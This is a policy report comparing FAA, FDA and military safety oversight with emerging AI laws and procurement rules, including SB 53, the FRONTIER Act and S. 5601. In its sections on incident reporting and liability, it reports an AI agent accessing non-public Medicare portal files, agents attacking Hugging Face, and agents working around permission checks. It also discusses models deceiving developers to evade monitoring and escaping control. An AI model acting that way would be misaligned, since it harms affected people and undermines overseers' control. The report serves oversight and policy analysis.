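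On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The department decided in May that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal. According to *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (Newsmax, 2026), a Reuters report, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea after President Trump took office. In a new agreement in May 2025, Boeing promised another $444.5 million for the families, a second fine of $243.6 million, and $455 million for its own compliance, safety and quality programs.

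O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, although he thought the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". A judge may refuse prosecutors' request to dismiss a charge only when dismissal is "clearly contrary to manifest public interest", so disagreeing with the prosecutors is not enough (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025).

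The appeals court upheld the dismissal on March 31, 2026, and then refused to rehear the families' appeals, as Curley (2026) reported in May in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. Boeing therefore has no conviction over its statements to the FAA. Payments from the second victims' fund were about to begin, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. The estate of each of the 346 people killed gets an equal share of about $1.3 million.

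WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors defended the settlement by arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing entirely. Boeing's lawyer also told the appeals court that more than 60 other families supported the deal. The two agreements totaled roughly $3.7 billion, including about $490 million in fines. They came only after two crashes and a criminal investigation, and nobody went to prison.

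### Reporting failures and grounding aircraft

After approval, a manufacturer must report to the FAA any failure, malfunction or defect in its product that caused an event on an official list, which includes certain fires, engine failures and flight-control faults that interfere with normal control. The report is due within 24 hours after the manufacturer determines that such an event has occurred, or later if the deadline falls on a weekend or holiday.

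The reporting period starts only when the manufacturer makes that determination, so a slow investigation can delay a report. However, airlines must also report serious faults in their aircraft, so the FAA may hear of a problem from them first.

If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. Airlines may not fly an affected aircraft unless they comply, for example by replacing a part or loading new software. The FAA can also ground a whole fleet at once. It grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash, and kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing redesigned MCAS. Regulators in several other countries had grounded it sooner.

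### Lawsuits after a crash

FAA approval generally does not stop injured people or victims' families from suing a manufacturer. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court let a widow pursue her claim that an FAA-certified engine was badly designed. Families are much less likely to recover money from the FAA, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government is immune from suits over how it chooses to check manufacturers' compliance.

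Boeing accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian Airlines crash in civil court, so jurors in the recent trials only had to decide how much it owed. A Chicago jury awarded nearly $50 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old passenger. In a Democracy Now interview republished in French by Fraternité as *Le jury accorde 50 millions de dollars à la famille d'une femme*, her mother, Nadia Milleron, says that by accepting responsibility Boeing avoided a trial over who in the company had made the decisions. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* reports that another family is preparing for a damages trial.

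Claims against individual executives have been harder to win. A Delaware court dismissed a suit seeking to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for the problems that led to the Alaska Airlines blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

Victims' families also sue to obtain evidence. On December 29, 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 crashed at Muan in South Korea after a bird strike, killing 179 people. Families of 53 victims are suing Boeing in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Why Jeju Air crash victims' families are taking Boeing to US courts* (2026). They want Boeing's bird-strike certification tests, its analyses of how systems could fail, and records on the electrical and hydraulic systems. US courts can order a company to hand over such documents before trial and can penalize one that destroys them.

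The families suing Boeing over the Jeju Air crash may not get as far as requesting documents. The court in Seattle had set a September deadline for Boeing to argue that the case belongs in Korea. But the families know roughly which documents to ask for, because the certification rules required Boeing to produce them. Someone suing an AI developer would have a harder time, since no rule lists the tests the developer must run.

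### Signatures and unreliable data in device submissions

A company that files a 510(k) has to include a "truthful and accurate" statement. A responsible person at the company signs it to affirm that, to the best of their knowledge, all the information in the filing is true and accurate and the filing omits no material fact.

Suppose an infusion pump passed nine dose-limit tests and failed a tenth. If the maker reported only the nine passes, every result in the file could be correct, but the person who signed it would have left out a material fact. System-card readers have no signed assurance that the developer also reported unfavorable tests.

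False statements to the FDA can lead to prosecution under the same criminal statute as false statements to the FAA. The FDA can also withdraw a premarket approval if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact.

A false submission to the FDA can also delay a company's other products. In 1991, after a scandal in which generic drug makers bribed FDA staff and submitted false data, the agency adopted its Application Integrity Policy. If it finds a pattern of conduct that makes a company's data unreliable, it can stop reviewing the data in that company's pending applications, including those for medical devices. The company usually has to investigate what happened, hire outside auditors and correct the problem before normal review resumes.

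A company is also responsible for data it buys. In 2024, the FDA warned device makers that some outside laboratories had fabricated results or copied them from other submissions. The FDA cannot find a device substantially equivalent if it cannot trust the tests, even when the maker did not know about the fraud.

### Reporting injuries and recalling devices

A device maker must report to the FDA when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the malfunction would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. For example, a maker would probably have to report that an infusion pump delivered ten times the set dose during a test in an empty ward. The maker has 30 calendar days to report, or five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial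 harm to public health.

Hospitals must also report a device-related death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, so the manufacturer cannot count on keeping a fatal malfunction secret.

Device manufacturers start most recalls themselves, and they usually have ten working days to tell the FDA about a recall meant to reduce a health risk. The FDA can order a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious health consequences, but it rarely needs to.

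### How premarket approval can block a lawsuit

In 1996, Charles Riegel's doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to open a blocked artery. The label advised against using it in arteries like Riegel's and gave a maximum pressure of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated the balloon to ten, and it burst. Riegel survived after emergency surgery and sued Medtronic under New York law, claiming that the catheter's design, label and manufacture were defective.

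In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that federal law blocked most of Riegel's claims over a Medtronic catheter that had FDA premarket approval. A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing device requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury that found the approved design unsafe would in effect have required Medtronic to sell a different design, which the company could not do without the FDA's permission.

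Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the court, argued that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, while the FDA weighs both. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to protect patients from dangerous devices and had not meant to take away their right to compensation.

A patient can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty, for example if a catheter came off the production line with thinner walls than the FDA had approved. Most 510(k) devices do not get this protection from lawsuits, because the Supreme Court decided in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that a review for equivalence does not impose the same kind of federal safety requirements as premarket approval. The court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval application and about 20 on a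 510(k).

Patients also cannot sue under state law solely because a maker deceived the FDA. The Supreme Court ruled in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that punishing such fraud is the agency's job. A patient whose device was approved on the basis of false data may therefore depend on the FDA to act.

### California's rules for AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, often called SB 53, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and involves certain dangers. These include help with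 mass-casualty weapons, serious crimes committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, and the model's escape from its developer's control.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic contents are a way to contact the company, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize:

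- the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework, and the results
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- other steps they took under the framework.

A system card can serve as this report. The law does not require an executive to sign it.

The statute bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. An exception protects good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. For instance, it would probably apply if Anthropic honestly misjudged how much Mythos 5.1 could help a weapons team. It would not protect a developer that knew of a test showing the opposite of what it published.

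Violations of SB 53 carry a penalty of up to $1 million each, and only the state attorney general can bring a case. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework. It can change the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Under SB 53, developers must therefore keep their current promises, but the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause.

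### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, so it also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and it uses largely the same definitions. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, and its penalties for repeat offenders are higher, at up to $3 million per violation after the first. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act.

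The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever their developers are based. Developers of models that could cause large-scale harm must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could cause such harm.

The EU AI Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Developers that do not sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in another way.

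Under the code's safety chapter, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each new high-risk model. In it, the developer has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. This is closer to a safety case than anything California requires, although most of it goes to the regulator, not the public.

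Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. For a developer with $20 billion in sales, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power similar to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft. But the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a defense ministry could not rely on it for those systems.

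### Which parts of a system card are still voluntary

Most of a long system card is still voluntary under California law. For the Mythos 5.1 card, the law required Anthropic to publish basic facts about the model and a summary of the catastrophic-risk work it did under its own framework. Anthropic did not have to publish the sections on model welfare and benchmark scores, or the results on political bias, factual accuracy and prompt injection, unless it had made one of those tests part of its catastrophic-risk assessment.

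Only some of the tests in the alignment assessment concern catastrophic risk under the law. Tests of whether the model could evade oversight do, because losing control of the model is one such risk, but a test of whether the model flatters users does not.

Even where the law requires disclosure, the developer chooses the tests, the passing score and much of the detail. California does not require developers to publish transcripts, the number of attempts or the version of the model they tested. A company could probably comply with a few pages, and a depot manager who needs to know how often a model invents part numbers would have no right to that figure.

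### Federal law on misleading claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims in any part of a system card, including the voluntary parts, if they are likely to mislead reasonable consumers in a way that matters to their decisions. It usually seeks an order requiring the company to stop making the claims, and can ask for fines if the company later breaks the order.

On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun weeks earlier, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The investigation does not mean that any company's system card was false.

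Investors have stronger protection than other readers. When a company registers shares for public sale in the United States, its chief executive, finance chief and a majority of its directors must sign the registration statement. Shareholders can sue if the statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or a material omission that makes it misleading. The law therefore gives shareholders a remedy if what Anthropic told them in November about its automated-research threshold was materially false, but it gives customers who relied on the Mythos 5.2 card no equivalent right to sue.

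### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would write many of California's duties into national law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 and that the House referred it to two committees.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a transparency report for each new frontier model, including the model's intended use and any general restrictions. A developer could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in the report. Prosecutors might find "knowingly" harder to prove than California's standard, which bans materially false or misleading statements but excuses reasonable ones made in good faith. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A lead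 auditor would sign a yearly report on whether a large developer followed its framework, but no executive would have to sign the transparency report.

Two of the bill's provisions would matter to a defense ministry. A developer could delay publishing the report on a model it supplied in confidence for national security reasons, provided it sent the report to the Commerce Department. A model that the US military used in secret might therefore have no public system card. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including lawful military use of such a model.

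The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The maximum penalty for defying an order would be $10 million per violation per day.

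Anthropic has circulated a rival draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only for a near-term risk of very large harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. A judge could block a hasty or politically motivated order, but a court hearing could take time. The FAA can ground an aircraft without a judge's permission.

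Congress has not passed either proposal. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

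The main change is that Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict. The July version would stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which would displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but to enact a bill they would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

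### How the reporting deadlines compare

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA rule for manufacturers | A failure that caused an event on the FAA's list | 24 hours after determining that it occurred | FAA |
| FDA rule for device makers | A death or serious injury the device may have caused, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days after learning of it, or 5 working days in urgent cases | FDA |
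| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours after learning of the incident, or of facts that make it reasonable to believe one occurred | New York's new AI office |

California also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

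New York's 72 hours looks almost as strict as the FAA's 24, but the kinds of event matter as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

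Except for deception, these incidents all involve actual harm, so California regulators may never learn about a model that escaped its controls but hurt nobody. An FDA investigator, by contrast, can learn about a pump that nearly killed someone.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. OpenAI told the government on September 10, 72 to 101 days later.

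The delay alone does not show that OpenAI would have missed a deadline, because each deadline runs from when the company learns of an event. The table gives the latest day, counting back from September 10, on which OpenAI could have learned of the access and still reported it on time, if the rule had applied.

| Rule | Latest discovery date | Would the event have qualified? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, 24 hours | September 9 | Only by analogy, and only if it resembled an event on the list |
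| RAISE Act, 72 hours | September 7 | Probably not, and the law was not yet in force |
| FDA, 5 working days | September 2 | Only by analogy, and only with an urgent risk to public health |
| SB 53, 15 days | August 26 | Probably not, unless the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk |
| FDA, 30 days | August 11 | Only by analogy, and only if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone |

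OpenAI would have missed every deadline in the table if it knew by the end of July, but it could have met several if it found the access in its logs in early September.

SB 53 probably did not require a report that the agent had opened the files, because opening files does not by itself injure anyone. An official at the agency that runs the portal would still have wanted to know at once, to find out what the agent had read and close the gap it had used. Australia's privacy law requires organizations to notify people about serious data breaches, but an agency cannot do that for a breach it doesn't know about.

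The FRONTIER Act would come closer to covering the case. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, and sets a 72-hour deadline. But the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could argue that it never lost control of the agent because it could still have stopped it at any time. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add wording on containing models.

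The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a high-risk model, which would have been met only if the breach was discovered on or after September 5. It is less clear whether the code would cover an agent that entered an Australian website, particularly if the model was not yet on sale in Europe.

Under all these rules, the report also goes to the developer's own regulator. OpenAI could have told regulators in California, New York or the EU within hours without telling anyone in Australia. When the FAA receives a report, it can warn every airline flying the same aircraft, but nobody has a comparable duty to warn the owners of other websites the same agent might enter.

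### Who pays when a model causes harm

Penalties under SB 53 go to the state, not to the victims of an incident. To be compensated, victims would have to sue the developer under ordinary law, usually for negligence. Developers' commercial terms often limit what a customer can recover, but they do not bind third parties, such as someone whose files an AI agent opened.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in negligence cases. US courts ask whether a company took reasonable care, and a recognized standard can help a jury decide what was reasonable. Following common practice is not always enough. In a 1932 case, a court held tugboat owners responsible for lost cargo because their boats had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although many other tugboats had none either. By the same reasoning, a developer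 could not excuse weak monitoring by showing that its competitors' monitoring was no better.

A jury can consider a voluntary standard and still decide that a company was careful without following it, so saying the standard has "legal force" is a slight overstatement. A victim must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, which can be hard when a customer chose the tools, wrote the system prompt and approved the agent's permissions.

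In a lawsuit, a system card could help either side. If a developer reports that its agents sometimes work around broken permission checks, then releases them without better monitoring, a victim could cite the card to show that the developer knew of the danger. The developer could cite the same passage as a warning that the customer ignored. Kierans and colleagues think careful documentation lowers a responsible company's legal risk, but a developer's lawyers may disagree and advise it to publish less.

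Crowell & Moring describe two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Kierans and colleagues suggest borrowing from nuclear power, where US law caps a plant's liability for an accident and guarantees a fund for victims. They propose certification by a federal body to enforce good practice, with a liability cap as an incentive to take part. Under *Riegel*, a device maker similarly gets protection from lawsuits only after the FDA's most demanding review. A cap for AI developers would be hard to justify if the review were as light as checking that a system card had been published.

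In the United States, military suppliers already have a defense against some lawsuits over equipment design. The Supreme Court recognized it in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned because he could not get out of a helicopter that had crashed into the sea. A contractor must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the contractor warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not. An AI vendor might struggle to show that anyone had approved precise specifications for a general-purpose model. It would also lose the defense if it left a known weakness out of its system card and never told the ministry about it.

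## What defense buyers already ask for, and their leverage

A defense ministry that wants evidence from an AI vendor can build on its existing practices. Armed forces often certify their own equipment, because civil regulators have little authority over it, and they have long written contracts that require suppliers to hand over safety records. The United States asks much less of companies that sell it language models.

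### How the services approve their own aircraft

The FAA does not generally certify military aircraft. Under a Defense Department directive, the Army, Navy and Air Force each decide whether their own aircraft are fit to fly. The Army grants airworthiness releases, the Navy grants flight clearances, and the Air Force grants military type certificates.

An Air Force program team starts with a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, that contains hundreds of criteria on structures, engines, software and other subjects. The team selects the criteria that apply to its aircraft, and an official called the technical airworthiness authority approves the selection. The team then collects evidence on whether the aircraft meets each one and reports the shortfalls. The Air Force can fly an aircraft that fails a criterion if an official of sufficient rank accepts the risk.

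The same service therefore wants the aircraft and approves it, whereas the FAA does not need the airliners it certifies. The Air Force keeps the airworthiness authority outside the program office to reduce schedule pressure, but both ultimately report to the same leaders. However, a service can weigh a danger against the need for a mission, which a civil regulator cannot do.

### Risk ratings in MIL-STD-882E

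MIL-STD-882E is the Defense Department's standard method for managing hazards in any kind of equipment. Engineers identify each hazard, rate it, reduce the risk, verify the reduction, and track the hazard until the equipment leaves service. Someone with the right authority must also accept any remaining risk. A program manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a high one goes to the service's top acquisition official, and a representative of the equipment's users must agree.

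For hardware, engineers rate a risk by combining severity with likelihood. They cannot estimate likelihood for software in the same way, so the standard replaces it with the amount of control the software has. The result is an index from 1 to 5:

| Role of the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, and nobody could intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
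| Acts alone, but a person or another system has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Needs a person or an independent backup to complete the action | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Supplies information that people use in their decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Has no part in safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the team must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 it can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires none of this work.

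Suppose the model at the spare-parts depot drafts an order for the explosive cartridge in an ejection seat. The wrong cartridge could kill a pilot, so the severity is catastrophic. If a clerk approves every order and a mechanic checks the part, the model probably belongs in the fourth row, which gives it index 3. If the model could place orders by itself and nobody checked the part before fitting it, the model would move to the top row and index 1.

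The team could not properly carry out the index 1 work on a language model, because its weights have no readable design to analyze. Under MIL-STD-882E, the team records unfinished work of this kind as a high risk, and the program manager must either pay for the missing analysis or ask the acquisition official to accept the risk. The depot could still use the model without the missing evidence, but a named person would have to answer for the decision.

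### Testing autonomous weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 version requires realistic tests of whether these weapons work as commanders expect against an enemy that adapts. Most of them also need a review by three senior officials before formal development and another before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need, and some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden attack.

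The directive also requires engineers to check that a software update has not damaged the safety features, and to test the weapon again if machine learning changes how it operates. A vendor could not quietly update a model inside such a weapon. However, the directive does not apply to a model that summarizes intelligence for the officers who choose targets, or to one that orders parts.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed broader coverage in June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require a senior official to approve each "high-consequence" use in writing. The department would first have to test the system under realistic conditions, document its intended missions and known failure modes, and arrange fallback procedures, logs and monitoring. AI that supports lethal targeting would have to count as high-consequence. The bill's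 definition also mentions mission-critical logistics, but its list of mandatory categories does not, so the Secretary of Defense could decide whether to include the depot.

A second bill, Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, would require new reviews of AI weapons after their abilities change significantly, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*.

### Documents a supplier must deliver

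American military contracts usually turn such requirements into deliverable documents through the Contract Data Requirements List, a standard form (DD 1423). For each document, the buyer enters a title, a delivery date, how often the supplier must update it, who receives it and whether the government must approve it. The entry refers to a data item description, a template that specifies the document's contents. The Defense Department has many of these templates, including ones for safety assessment reports, software test reports and software version descriptions.

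The buyer of an aircraft display could require a new version description with every software update and refuse any update that lacks one. The supplier would have agreed to this in the contract, so the buyer would not need a regulator to enforce it. A standard defense clause also lets the contracting officer withhold 10% of the contract price until the supplier delivers acceptable technical data.

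The method has weak points. A buyer that forgets to require a document has to negotiate for it later, when the supplier can charge whatever it likes. A supplier can also deliver a bad document on time, as BAE Systems did with the Nimrod safety case, so the buyer needs staff who can recognize one. The withholding clause is used in contracts for equipment developed for the military and does not normally apply to commercial software.

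### What federal buyers request from language-model vendors

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not build partisan judgments into a model's answers.

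The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must request at least four things when they invite bids for a language model:

- the acceptable use policy, which separates permitted from forbidden uses
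- model, system or data cards
- help for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be an email inbox.

A vendor can meet the second item with the card it already publishes. Russell Vought, OMB's director, described such cards as giving "all essential information" about a product, which is more than Anthropic claims for its own cards. OMB sets no minimum for the tests a card must cover and does not require the card to describe the version or safeguards the agency will receive.

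An agency can request more information if the planned use justifies it, including training steps that affect accuracy, system prompts, content filters, bias tests and their methods, and any changes a reseller has made to the developer's model. Vought also told agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features. A reseller may have little to disclose because it relies on what the developer is willing to share.

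OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights. Reviewers lose little without the weights, since nobody can find a safety argument by reading them. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring. A buyer could still ask for a hash of the weights file to identify the version.

The rules do not apply to national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to follow them there as far as practicable. The legal definition covers systems used for intelligence, command and control, or weapons, and those that handle classified information. It excludes routine business applications, including logistics. The depot's ordering model would therefore probably fall under the OMB rules if its network is unclassified, and a contracting officer would then have to request a system card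 for it. The officer could skip the card for a model that helps choose targets, even though that use is more dangerous.

Agencies should also make the disclosure requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The phrase also matters under the False Claims Act, because a company that knowingly makes a false statement material to a government payment can owe three times the government's loss. A vendor that supplies a system card under such a contract may therefore face a legal risk that it would not face by posting the same card on its website. Courts would still have to decide which of the card's statements were material to the payment.

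The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it.

### The Pentagon's memo of October 20

The Pentagon issued its own instructions seven months after OMB's March 2026 deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. John Tenaglia, who heads defense pricing and contracting policy, signed the memo on October 20, 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the memo's three templates. The office that needs the AI uses one to choose which documents to request, another has standard wording to tell bidders what to submit, and the third has language for the contract. Military departments and agencies must comply with the OMB rules, but they can adapt the wording to the risk and complexity of a purchase.

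The trade publication MeriTalk reports that a contractor must respond within 15 business days after the government sends written notice of an apparent violation. Subcontractors that help supply the AI must also comply, which matters when a software company builds its product on someone else's model.

None of this was designed as safety assurance. As Harper and MeriTalk describe them, the templates help officials determine whether a model is truthful and neutral, but do not call for a hazard analysis, tests of the delivered version or a case for using the model in a particular job. If the depot's model invented a part number, an official could argue that it had failed to answer a factual question truthfully. If it placed an order without permission, the official would have no obvious ground for complaint under the principles. The response time is also slow for operational use. At 500 orders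 a day, the depot could place 7,500 orders in the 15 working days before the vendor replied, and the reply might be an explanation instead of a fix.

Vought noted that agencies may use the disclosures to compare bids if they announce the criteria in advance. A ministry could therefore award points for a system card that covers the configuration being offered, though it would have to write those criteria itself.

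### S. 5601 and security reports

S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would require large AI suppliers to keep the Pentagon informed after the sale as well. Senators Gillibrand and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, a covered company must have, or be seeking, Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

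A software firm with only a $5 million depot contract would be exempt even if it used a leading model. The model's developer would be covered only if its own defense contracts reached the threshold.

The Senate bill would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to write the detailed regulations. Companies would submit information with their bids on how they vet staff, control access to their models and guard against theft. They would also have to disclose past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions by their models, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). At least every 90 days, they would recertify that the information was still accurate and complete. A model can be released and withdrawn in less than 90 days, as Fable 5.1 was.

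A company would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, such as stolen weights. Accounts of the seven-day notice differ. According to Vincent, companies would have to report a vulnerability or worrying behavior within seven days of discovering that it is material. According to The Vanguard USA, the secretary would have seven days to tell the armed services committees about an urgent report. Both duties could apply, but only the one Vincent describes would give the Pentagon information it didn't already have.

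On that reading, S. 5601 would cover incidents that state laws probably miss, such as the Medicare portal case, because an unprompted autonomous action could be reportable even if it injured no one. But the bill mostly concerns espionage, theft and sabotage, so a company could comply fully without telling the depot how often its model orders the wrong part.

According to The Vanguard USA, the notice system grew out of Gillibrand's June bill, which defines an incident in more detail. The bill's definition covers deceptive behavior, unauthorized autonomous action and increased cyberattack ability, but only if the company had not already disclosed them to the department. Such a rule would give vendors a reason to include awkward findings in the documents they supply with a bid.

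S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse unless the current Congress passes it. Banks also wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Vought in October, asking that the Pentagon obtain security information from AI developers. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* notes that the letter created no binding requirement.

### The defense authorization bill

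S. 5601 probably has its best chance of becoming law this year as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defense policy. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) gives the act's status as of November 17. The House passed its version on July 22, 216 to 212. A Senate committee approved another version, but a vote to open debate failed in July, and the full Senate has not taken it up since. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise. Senator Tim Kaine expects the compromise to be settled at the same time as defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

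Both chambers drafted their versions before Banks and Gillibrand introduced S. 5601. The closest House proposal is Representative Ronny Jackson's amendment, which appears in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would have the Pentagon write guidance on insider threats for AI contractors, but it expressly lets them ignore that guidance and includes no duty to report.

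Other House proposals would cover some of the evidence that S. 5601 leaves out. A subcommittee draft would create a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents, including when a system operates outside its approved limits or performs much worse than before. Contractors' employees would have some protection from retaliation for reporting, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). Representative Janelle Bynum's amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would require a parts list for military AI that describes the original model and any version retrained for the Defense Department. This list would resolve some of the questions about versions that system cards leave open.

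If no compromise passes by January 3, 2027, the new Congress will start over under Democratic committee leaders. Representative Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee, wants to examine contracts awarded to private companies.

### Rules that favor the vendor's own documents

Pentagon buyers cannot simply require the same documentation for a chatbot as for an aircraft. Since 1994, federal law has directed agencies to prefer commercial products when these meet the need. For commercial software, agencies generally accept the license that other customers get, rely on the vendor's quality checks, and do not demand technical information that the vendor does not customarily make public. These rules favor documents like system cards, which vendors have already written for the public.

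Congress had good reasons for this policy. Companies with large civilian markets often refused military work because of its special accounting and paperwork, and the military paid more for older technology. A language model that millions of people use also gets more varied testing than one built for a single depot.

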